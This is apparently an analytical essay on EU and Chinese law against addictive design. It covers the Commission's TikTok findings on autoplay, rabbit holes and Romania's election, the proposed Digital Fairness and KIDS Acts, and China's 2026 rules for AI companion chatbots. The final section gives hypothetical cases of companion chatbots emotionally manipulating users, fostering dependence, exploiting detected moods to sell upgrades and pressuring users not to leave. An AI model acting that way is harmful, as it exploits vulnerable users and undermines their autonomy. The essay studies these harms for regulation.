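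In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objects to infinite scroll (a feed with no last page), autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argues that TikTok constantly "rewards" users with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". It says that, according to scientific research, this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.

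This theory doesn't require TikTok to have deceived anyone. The alleged wrong resembles pressure as Noggle describes it, in which a person acts against her own better judgement. But "autopilot mode" is a loose description, and the Commission's summary doesn't include the size of the effect or the number of users affected.

The Commission makes a more concrete complaint about TikTok's risk assessment, which is that the company disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These are better indicators of compulsive use than total viewing time. A nurse who enjoys four hours of cooking videos on her day off might open the app twice, while a fifteen-year-old who can't stop using it might open it sixty times and still be using it at two in the morning.

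The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards inadequate because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. Hongguo's reminders are as easy to ignore as TikTok's screen-time tools.

The Commission suggested that TikTok could disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. It based its view on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, as well as a review of the research and interviews with experts, including some in behavioural addiction.

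TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers now want to test whether "addictive" is the correct term. The Commission may not need to show that it is, because Article 34 refers to serious consequences for well-being. A child who regularly loses sleep could suffer those without an addiction that a doctor would recognise.

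The law firm Slaughter and May asked whether the Commission may force a platform to redesign itself if doing so could immediately destroy much of the platform's value to creators and advertisers. Article 35 lists changes to a service's design among the possible measures, so the Act allows for a redesign. But the measures must be proportionate, and TikTok could argue that stronger breaks would achieve enough without ending infinite scroll. The Commission would need evidence of what each feature does, not just of how much people use TikTok.

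### A simple model of a rabbit hole

The Commission's second case concerns "rabbit holes", in which a feed shows someone more and more of the same kind of content. A small model can illustrate how this might happen, though it does not reproduce TikTok's code.

Suppose a feed arrives in batches of 100 videos, and 10 videos in the first batch are about weight loss. The user engages with 40% of these, perhaps by watching to the end, and with 20% of the others. She has then engaged with 4 weight-loss videos and 18 others, so weight loss accounts for 18% of her engagements. If the system fills the next batch in proportion to her engagement, 18% of it will be about weight loss.

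If s is the topic's share of one batch, its share of the next is:

next share = 2s / (1 + s)

The 2 is there because she engages with the topic twice as often as with anything else.

| Batch | Weight-loss videos | Videos she engages with, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22 |
| 2 | 18% | 24 |
| 3 | 31% | 26 |
| 4 | 47% | 29 |
| 5 | 64% | 33 |

Her tastes don't change, but the ratio of weight-loss videos to others doubles with each batch, from 1:9 at the start to 16:9 at the end. Her engagement rises by about half, so a company that judged the feed by engagement would think it had improved. The figures would be the same for a topic such as woodwork.

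The model may also explain why some remedies wear off. If the user resets her feed after the fifth batch, the topic's share drops to 10%, but four batches later it is back at 64%. If she presses a "not interested" button that halves the share once, it falls to 32% and then climbs to 48% and 65%. A lasting remedy has to change the rule the feed follows. For example, the company could cap the topic at 20% or stop treating the extra viewing as a request for more.

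Real feeds combine many signals and try out new topics, and people get bored, all of which would slow or stop the spiral. If she engaged with the topic only 1.2 times as often as with the rest, it would fill just 19% of the fifth batch. Finding out whether a particular feed creates rabbit holes therefore requires measurement.

### The findings on rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed, "For You", creates such risks. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the algorithm recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if it is about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission says this endless repetition can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. It warned that videos about weight and beauty ideals can cause anxiety, lower self-esteem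 or worsen an existing eating disorder, as the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) reported.

Investigators deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the examples of "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", a trend about being thin. One such video may be harmless, but officials described chains of hundreds or even thousands. The case differs from a dispute over content moderation because TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still have the same problem.

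Martin reports that the Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and studied some 20,000 videos. Specialists in mental health and system design helped with the analysis. Officials told reporters they didn't need the exact algorithm. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, but this also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests. TikTok can examine the Commission's file.

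People who are already unhappy may look for sad videos, so a stream of them doesn't prove that the feed made anyone sad. A randomised trial could separate the two effects, and TikTok appears to have had the means to run one. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal review that described a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't establish what the feed caused, but comparing the whole group with other users could show whether the changes worked.

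TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which spaces out similar videos on themes that may become harmful when repeated. The Commission considers it ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's stated wish to see less of something.

TikTok had recognised part of the problem in its 2025 risk report. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the report handles what TikTok calls "Concentrated Content". The company accepts that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. But it gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes extended use and comparing oneself with others, with the risk rated medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

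The evidence for the improvement is weak. As Isola points out, TikTok partly bases the lower rating on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so counting removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same sad theme. TikTok also doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates. A useful measure would be how often users get long runs of similar videos on these themes, with and without dispersion.

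The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would change the feed most. People can't help spending time on something that upsets them, so the change would put their considered choices ahead of their impulses. *Choosing the Right Weights* also assumes that considered choices should come first. The Commission bases its legal case on welfare, but this remedy also protects autonomy.

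Leaving viewing time out of a feed's algorithm isn't a complete solution, because deliberate actions can be misleading too. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that people may like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, not because they want to see more of it. Many users also rarely press anything, so the algorithm would have less data about them and might give worse recommendations to someone who just wants woodwork videos.

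Addressing one set of findings could also make the other problem worse. A more varied feed may help someone stuck in videos about weight loss, but it could add to the compulsive scrolling that the Commission objected to in February, so TikTok would have to measure both effects. China's campaign against "information cocoons" could have the same side effect.

### Where the TikTok case stands

TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresent its architecture and its commitment to safety (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

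By early December 2026 the Commission had made no final decision on either set of findings. After each set, TikTok could examine the file and reply in writing, while the Commission consulted the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reported that a fine could come in 2027. ByteDance doesn't publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped for as much as 186 billion US dollars in 2025. 6% of that would be about 11 billion dollars.

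Users keep the same feed while a long case runs. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie argues that the Commission needn't wait, since the Act allows interim measures where users risk serious harm. But ordering a company to rebuild its feed before it has answered the evidence would be drastic, particularly if the remedy turned out not to work.

The Commission has also been investigating rabbit-hole effects on Instagram since May 2024, and in July 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design on Instagram and Facebook. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation inspired part of the proposed KIDS Act, which would prevent platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

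### Romania's 2024 election

The findings about compulsive use and body image fit the welfare account. The Commission's other major case about TikTok's feed concerns damage to an election, which matters even if no voter loses sleep or money.

Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that Romanian authorities then sent the European Commission classified documents about massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, which bot networks had allegedly amplified. In December, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok.

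The proceedings concern what TikTok did about such risks, including the risk that coordinated fake accounts would exploit its recommender system. Article 34 requires companies to analyse intentional manipulation of their service, including through inauthentic or automated use. In the rabbit-hole model, a thousand bots that watch a candidate's videos to the end could raise the videos' share of other people's feeds, because the system would count the bots as interested viewers. The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess this danger properly or take reasonable measures against it, but doesn't have to prove that the manipulation changed the election result.

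In an April 2025 report, TikTok said that it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences during 2024, and more than 5,500 items about the election for breaking its misinformation rules, according to Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*. Like the removal figures in TikTok's risk report, these don't show how widely the algorithm had recommended the material before TikTok took it down.

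In October 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that TikTok risked a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover. Investigators were still gathering evidence, some of it from elections in other member states. Hodea stresses that nobody had found TikTok guilty.

### The risk of political control

The US government has criticised EU platform rules as censorship. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance attacked the annulment of the Romanian vote and argued that a democracy was not very strong to begin with if some foreign digital advertising could destroy it.

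A serious argument supports this criticism. The Act defines neither "civic discourse" nor a negative effect on it, and the Commission, which enforces these duties, is a political body with policies of its own. A platform that fears a fine of billions may quietly demote lawful but controversial posts, and their authors may never find out why. In Romania, the candidate whom the alleged campaign helped was a critic of NATO, so his supporters had an obvious reason to doubt that anyone involved was neutral. China's requirement that platforms promote mainstream values shows how far officials can take the protection of public order.

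Regnier replies that the Commission wants to make sure that an election result reflects only the will of the voters, not to influence who wins. He also says that it asked TikTok for information and examined the evidence before opening the case, rather than opening it automatically when the Romanian documents arrived. A Romanian court, not the Commission, annulled the vote under Romanian law.

The Act supports this reply. It doesn't require platforms to promote official values, and it doesn't let the Commission set the order of a trending list. Free expression and media pluralism are among the interests platforms must protect, and Article 35 requires them to consider fundamental rights when they choose their measures. A platform that buried lawful criticism to please the Commission could therefore breach the same articles. TikTok can also contest a Commission decision in the EU's courts, which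 can annul it.

These protections are real, but they don't clarify what "civic discourse" means. The Commission's case is strongest against fake accounts, because an inspector can look for them without judging the candidate's opinions, and the same test would apply to bots that supported a pro-EU candidate. Its case would be much weaker if a real person posted a lawful but misleading video about a candidate and millions of real people chose to watch it. A regulator who wanted TikTok to recommend that video less would have to explain what healthy public debate looks like, and the Act provides no definition.

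## EU consumer law on dark patterns and addictive design

EU consumer law applies to businesses of every size, whereas the Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies only to the largest platforms. The main question under consumer law is whether a business has distorted a consumer's decision. The Commission has proposed two laws that would bring compulsive use of apps under similar rules: the EU KIDS Act, for minors, on 17 September 2026, and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments sit, can still change or reject both proposals.

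### The test of a distorted decision

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's general law against unfair selling. Under its main clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (roughly the care and honesty that people can reasonably expect from a trader) and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour, or is likely to. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying, paying for or keeping a product.

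Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which borrows much of this wording, the directive doesn't require significant harm or any loss to the consumer. A pharmacy that lies to a smoker about his test results to sell him nicotine patches breaches the directive even if he quits and lives ten years longer. Consumer law is therefore closer than the AI Act to the autonomy account, at least when somebody is selling something.

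If a retailer's shopping assistant waits until a customer is lonely one evening to offer her a 60-euro jacket, an authority would have to argue that exploiting her mood falls short of professional diligence and impaired her judgement. But the retailer couldn't defend itself by saying the sum is small.

The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. An authority can find these practices unfair without considering what consumers would otherwise have decided.

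Authorities normally apply the test to an average consumer, but they can use a lower standard if the practice foreseeably affects a group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". A healthy middle-aged adult who is temporarily lonely doesn't obviously belong to any such group.

### The gap in Article 25

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act looks like a general ban on dark patterns, interface designs that deceive or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make. It forbids online platforms, except small ones, from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

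The second paragraph of Article 25 exempts every practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law covers, which excludes most of the familiar cases. The directive covers a fake countdown that hurries people into buying a flight, and data protection law covers a pop-up that hides the button for refusing to share personal data. Article 25 applies only to the remaining practices, such as a platform making its form for reporting illegal posts almost impossible to find.

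It also applies only to platforms, so it doesn't cover a shop that sells its own goods online. The directive does, but an authority has to prove each part of the test unless the practice is on the blacklist. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, accepts in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design. She argues that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments.

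### A general ban and a longer blacklist

The Digital Fairness Act would repeal the directive and move its substance into a regulation. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would replace 27 national versions of the rules with one. The change would also let the Commission enforce consumer law itself in some cases, which it can do only with rules that apply directly.

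The most general addition is Article 10, which bans online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the wording follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface, which closes the gap left by the older law. However, Article 25 protects "free and informed decisions" of any kind, while Article 10 refers to consumers and their economic behaviour, so it may apply less clearly to a design that steers how people vote.

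Ten deceptive designs would join the blacklist, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. If a streaming service kept asking a customer to reconsider after she cancelled, for example, an authority would have to prove only the repeated requests, not that anyone gave in.

The Commission could add to these ten by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers from the legislature. At present only the legislature can change the blacklist, which is a slow process, while a company can redesign a cancellation page in an afternoon. The constitutional objection is that the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new outright ban may be one of them. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*,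 welcome the power but think it is too narrow, because the Commission could update only the digital part of the list. They also call the Act's title a misnomer, since the Act would also cover unfair selling offline.

Article 5(3) would change who counts as vulnerable. Besides disability, age and credulity, it covers "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues read this as recognising that circumstances can make people vulnerable, whatever category they belong to. Domínguez de Olazábal is much more critical, arguing that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them.

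Both have a point, because the new wording covers more kinds of cause but requires a serious effect. A recent bereavement would probably qualify. The retailer would say that one lonely evening is not grave. An authority could cite the retailer's own trial, in which customers were four and a half times as likely to buy the jacket that evening as the next morning. A judge might still think "gravity" means something more serious than a lonely evening.

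According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which would have suited this case better. Article 12 of the proposal is narrower, banning advertising based on profiling only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. It would not cover an advertisement timed for when she is lonely unless the inference about her mood counted as health data.

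### How lost time becomes a consumer harm

Consumer law is hard to apply to a free video app because the app doesn't sell its users anything. A student who meant to watch for ten minutes and stopped after forty has bought nothing. The Commission's proposal covers addictive design only "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C commercial practices", meaning practices of a business towards consumers. To apply the ordinary test to the student's case, an authority has to find a transactional decision that the app distorted.

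Article 3(3) makes clear that continuing to use a service is itself a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues describe this as consolidating the existing interpretation of the directive. The EU's Court of Justice had accepted in 2013 that deciding to enter a shop can count as a transactional decision, and the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive had extended the idea to scrolling through a feed. The app earns money by showing advertisements, so its business depends on whether the user stays.

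Under that rule, the student makes a transactional decision when the next video starts and she keeps watching. If the app's design appreciably impaired her ability to make that decision, and she would otherwise have put the phone down, the design distorted her economic behaviour. This part of the test requires only a distorted decision, so it can be met even though she lost half an hour of sleep and no money.

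Impairment is still hard to prove. Suppose a company finds that the average session lasts 40 minutes with autoplay and 25 without. This doesn't establish that autoplay impaired anyone's judgement, because it also saves people from tapping the screen between videos they are happy to watch. Asking people beforehand how long they wanted to watch would give better evidence. If those who planned on 20 minutes watched for 22 without autoplay and 40 with it, convenience would be a poor explanation for the extra time.

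As a side effect, Article 3(3) would also narrow the ban on dark patterns in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. That ban exempts whatever the directive covers, and the proposal says that references to the directive must be read as references to the new regulation. Article 25 would therefore cover less as more decisions count as transactional. A design that manipulates people into scrolling would mostly fall under consumer law, even on the largest platforms, though those platforms would still have to assess systemic risks.

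The Commission also puts a price on lost time. Its impact assessment estimates that the Act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, a figure that includes the value of time. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026), gives more of the calculation. The Commission expects consumers to avoid €88.4 billion in economic losses between 2025 and 2035, and reaches €13.7 billion a year once it adds the time that unfair practices waste. Spread evenly, the €88.4 billion is roughly €8 to 9 billion a year, which would leave about €5 billion for time. (If the ten-year total discounts future losses, as such totals often do, time accounts for less than that.)

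The €5 billion estimate is about €11 a year for each of the EU's 450 million people. If an hour is worth €10, that is roughly one hour per person per year, compared with 91 hours for the imaginary autoplay user. The estimate therefore can't include most scrolling as a loss that the Act would prevent. It also covers the whole Act, including measures on subscriptions and misleading prices, so it doesn't measure the cost of addictive design alone.

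北京商报 puts companies' continuing compliance costs at €678 million a year, about a twentieth of the estimated benefit. The benefits would still be more than ten times the costs if people's time were given no monetary value, so the economic case for the Act as a whole doesn't depend on that value, though the case for the rules on addictive design depends on it much more. Compliance costs are separate from the advertising revenue that platforms would lose if people scrolled less.

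### Which features count as addictive

Lawyers have used the term "addictive design" for years without an agreed meaning. The European Parliament's 2023 resolution on the subject described it as features that lead to "behaviour-related risks and harms", including forms of digital addiction. This description defines the features by their effects but leaves those effects vague. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) found no official legal definition in August 2025, and the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) reported the same problem in March 2026. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions.

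The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act both rely on the idea of "compulsive or excessive" use. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Article 9 of the KIDS Act would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms from designing or running their services in ways that are intended or likely to encourage such use by minors. Because "likely" is enough, an authority would not have to show that the company intended this effect or that any particular child experienced it. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act applies a similar idea to consumers in general, but the consequence is much weaker because the company mostly has to provide an off switch.

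| Feature | Adults, under the Digital Fairness Act | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| The ten blacklisted deceptive designs | Banned | Banned |
| Autoplay and endless feeds | On, with an off switch | Social media and video platforms may not use them without meaningful breaks |
| Notifications meant to draw people back | On, with an off switch, if unrelated to the user's own activity | Social media and video platforms may not use them |
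| Streaks and other rewards for returning regularly | On, with an off switch | Social media and video platforms may not pressure minors to return or lose benefits |
| Virtual currencies that users buy with real money | Allowed if the trader shows prices in real money | Off until a parent approves |

The rule on virtual currencies comes from the Digital Fairness Act. The other limits for minors come mainly from the KIDS Act, which would also ban rewards for posting or livestreaming. The Digital Fairness Act's list also includes certain AI features that encourage people to keep interacting, and chatbots have their own additional rules.

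The KIDS Act would also restrict access to social media and video-sharing platforms. Children under 13 generally could not have their own accounts, except on some services that a guardian controls. At 13 and 14, they could have a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, limited to an hour a day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*. From 15 they could open an account alone, but the design rules would protect them until they turned 18. China's Article 8 has no exact threshold like the one-hour limit. Children could evade that limit in the same ways as China's gaming limits, for example by using a parent's phone.

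The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines under the Digital Services Act already recommend that platforms adapt their recommender systems for minors and turn off by default the features that contribute to excessive use. The KIDS Act would make some of these recommendations binding and extend design duties to games, chatbots and app stores.

Its design rules would apply to every user unless the company has established that they are over 18. An adult who declines to prove her age would get the children's version, without streaks or an endless feed. This would unintentionally give her something close to what digital-rights groups want for everyone. The rules would also give platforms a strong reason to check everyone's age, which many of those groups would dislike.

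### An off switch or a different default

EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), published months before the proposal, recommended that features that reward people for spending time or money be off unless a user turns them on. The Commission considered such a rule for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission's impact assessment rejected it, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience.

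A default setting can determine the outcome for most users even when all of them are free to change it. Suppose an app has 100 users, of whom 20 want autoplay off, 30 want it on and 50 don't care, and only half of those with a preference ever open the settings. If autoplay starts on, 10 people switch it off and 90 keep it, including 10 who would rather not have it. If it starts off, 15 switch it on and 85 go without, including 15 who would have liked it.

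The example also gives the Commission some support, because turning autoplay off by default inconveniences people too, and in this case slightly more of them. But the harm to them is less serious. They have to tap the screen, and the annoyance reminds them that they can change the setting. When autoplay is on by default, people who can't stop watching may lose hours, and an off switch is as weak a remedy for them here as it is under China's rules.

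Public opinion doesn't settle the question. In the Commission's 2025 consultation, 70% of respondents wanted binding rules on addictive design, as Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reported. Domínguez de Olazábal cites 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design as preferring that users opt in to such features. If those supporters are the same 70%, about 41% of all respondents preferred opt-in. People who answer consultations on consumer law are also not a random sample of the public.

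She also fears a repeat of cookie banners. Companies made the legal right to refuse tracking tedious to use, and people's annoyance became an argument against privacy law. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, makes the same comparison. Article 29 of the proposal partly addresses this problem by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. The ban would presumably cover hiding the switch six menus deep, but it would not help if the switch were easy to find and hardly anyone used it.

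Companies could also use the switch as a defence. If an authority accused a company of manipulating people through endless scrolling, contrary to Article 10, the company could reply that users could have turned it off. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to rule out this defence, and it should. A duty to provide a switch doesn't imply that everything the switch controls is fair, but a company with billions at stake would certainly argue that it does.

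Rules about features may also fail to address why companies build them. Albert, Sax and Helberger argued in *Digital Fairness Act* (May 2026) that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models" and from how much more companies know than their users. An adult could switch off autoplay, streaks and notifications and still have a feed that ranks videos by expected watch time. For children, the KIDS Act would cover ranking too, by stopping platforms from relying solely on engagement signals. In *A childhood free of exploitation* (2026), Child Helpline International and Børns Vilkår had asked for recommendations based on engagement or profiling to be off by default for children and replaced with ones that use only active signals, such as likes.

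### Objections from industry and researchers

Companies mostly argued against a new law. In *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Goutbeek (2025) found that Apple, Google, TikTok and others all said in their submissions that existing EU law already deals with these harms. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) wanted better-funded authorities, closer coordination between countries and EU guidance on addictive design.

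Enforcement has been weak, but the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law also found gaps in the law itself. According to the law firm Freshfields, the review concluded that the Digital Services Act doesn't apply to all relevant traders, and that it was unclear whether addictive features could meet a high threshold of harm set elsewhere in EU law. The Commission also says in its proposal that the directive dates from before the "attention economy". Even with twice the staff, an authority would have struggled to explain which purchase an endless feed distorts.

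The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category" because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and, it says, no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction. It adds that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

Neither test requires a diagnosis, which weakens the medical part of this objection. The circularity complaint is more serious, because "excessive" has no meaning without a baseline. The baseline could be the amount of use that damages health, which is the welfare account, or the amount the person intended, which is closer to the autonomy account. Domínguez de Olazábal uses the second standard when she objects to companies that test how to keep people online "beyond our intentions". By that standard, the student's forty minutes are excessive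 but the nurse's four hours are not. Most novel reading wouldn't be excessive either, although many readers have stayed up late to finish a novel against their better judgement.

In *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2025) argues that EU policy treats compulsive use as a response to stimuli such as autoplay and notifications, and plays down personal, social and structural reasons for it. A teenager who scrolls all night because she is miserable at school, for example, won't be much happier without autoplay. Mbioh still supports proportionate rules on design, combined with measures such as early identification of people in difficulty. His objection applies equally to the new proposals, and is a good reason to expect modest results from an off switch and to measure them.

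### Enforcement and timetable

A company that failed to provide the switch could not defend itself by arguing that its users were unharmed. Under Article 5(4)(c) of the Digital Fairness Act, any breach of the new digital rules would automatically be unfair, so an authority would not have to prove that the breach distorted a consumer's decision. For widespread infringements across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. That power depends partly on a separate reform of cross-border enforcement, which the Commission proposed on the same day.

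The KIDS Act would mostly use existing authorities, and those that enforce the Digital Services Act would supervise social media, video platforms and app stores. Galissaire warns that a single product or feature may then fall under that Act, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law at once. For example, the Commission has already objected to autoplay on TikTok as a systemic risk, the KIDS Act would restrict it for minors, and the Digital Fairness Act would require an off switch for adults.

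Neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when the Commission published it, and both proposals were still at the start of the legislative process in early December 2026. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after entering into force. Even if the Parliament and the Council agreed on a text within a year, which would be fast, companies would not have to provide the switch before late 2028.

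## Emotional dependence on chatbots in Chinese and EU rules

AI companions are chatbots built for personalised, emotionally engaging conversation. Users of services such as Character.AI and Replika can customise a companion and may grow strongly attached to it, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) explain for the European Parliament's research service. China has had national rules for these services since 15 July 2026, and the EU's proposed KIDS Act would regulate them for minors.

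Both texts are meant to prevent emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for companionship or comfort so much that it harms the user or displaces human relationships. A rule against this is harder to write than a rule against autoplay, because a video app can remove autoplay and still show the same videos, but a companion that nobody could become attached to would be little use to a lonely person.

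### Which services China's measures cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services on 10 April 2026. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, Article 2 covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public sustained emotional interaction.

The December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China did not include the word "sustained" and covered emotional interaction of any length. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft's impact would depend on whether it applied only to companion chatbots or to virtually all chatbots. The final version is narrower. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), it excludes customer service, factual questions and answers,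 work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

The measures therefore cover a virtual girlfriend but not a bank's help bot. General assistants are harder to classify. A student might ask one about chemistry and then about her parents' divorce every night for a month. The company built a study aid, but her conversations about the divorce are both sustained and emotional. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 that it is unclear how much counts as emotional interaction, since people understand "emotion" differently.

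### From "algorithmic manipulation" to emotional manipulation

The regulator changed several important provisions between the draft and the final text.

| | December 2025 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden ways of inducing unreasonable decisions | Algorithmic manipulation, misleading information, emotional traps and the like | Emotional manipulation or other means |
| Must the decision harm the user? | No such condition | Yes, it must harm the user's legitimate rights and interests |
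| After two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder of the time spent |
| Virtual relatives or partners for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Simulated relatives for elderly users | Banned | Guidance and risk warnings instead |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The draft did not define "algorithmic manipulation" (算法操纵). The term could have covered a program that learns which character a user finds hardest to resist and offers it just as she is about to close the app, even if the character never makes an emotional appeal. Under Article 8 of the final measures, an official would have to classify this practice as one of the "other means", which is possible but gives the company more room to argue that the article does not cover it.

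The new harm condition probably matters more. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a bus driver that it will be lonely if he goes to bed, and he stays up until three before an early shift. Under the draft, an official would only have had to show that the company used an emotional trap to induce an unreasonable decision. Now the official must also show that the decision harmed the driver's rights or interests. Lost sleep might qualify, since the measures, unlike the EU's AI Act, don't require the harm to be significant. But the change moves the rule from the autonomy account towards the welfare account.

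The draft also treated emotional manipulation, like verbal abuse, as a way of damaging someone's dignity and mental health. The final version still treats verbal abuse this way, but mentions emotional manipulation only in the ban on inducing unreasonable decisions. That ban may therefore not cover a companion chatbot that torments a user with displays of jealousy but never gets her to do anything unreasonable.

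It could still fall under a separate ban in Article 8, which Latham & Watkins summarise as covering excessive catering to users, making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and harming their relationships with real people. Excessive catering is a good description of a chatbot that agrees with everything a person says. But the "and" leaves it unclear whether a company must do all three to break the rule. If it must, the ban would give little protection to people who had no close relationships when they started using the app, though they may be the most likely to become dependent. Treating each as a separate offence would make more sense.

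### Reminders and intervention

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes one reminder after two hours of continuous use and another when a user shows signs of dependence. But Latham & Watkins list both as duties towards users who show such signs. Xinhua's description is more plausible because the draft measures put the reminders in separate articles and applied the two-hour rule to everyone.

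If a user expresses extreme emotions, the company must respond with calming content and encourage her to seek help. If her life is at risk, it must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. The draft also required a staff member to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of suicide. Latham & Watkins' summary of the final measures doesn't include that duty.

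To notice dependence, a company has to monitor how its users feel, and it could use the same information to exploit them, for example by identifying when a woman who is too attached to her companion is most likely to pay for an upgrade. The measures limit this risk only partly. Companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, and explicit consent to share conversations with others unless the law provides otherwise. Users can copy or delete their chat histories.

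Article 19 requires companies to give users an easy way to leave. When a user asks to stop, for instance by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the company must end the service promptly and may not use further conversation to keep the user from leaving. An inspector can test this by saying goodbye to the chatbot and reading its reply.

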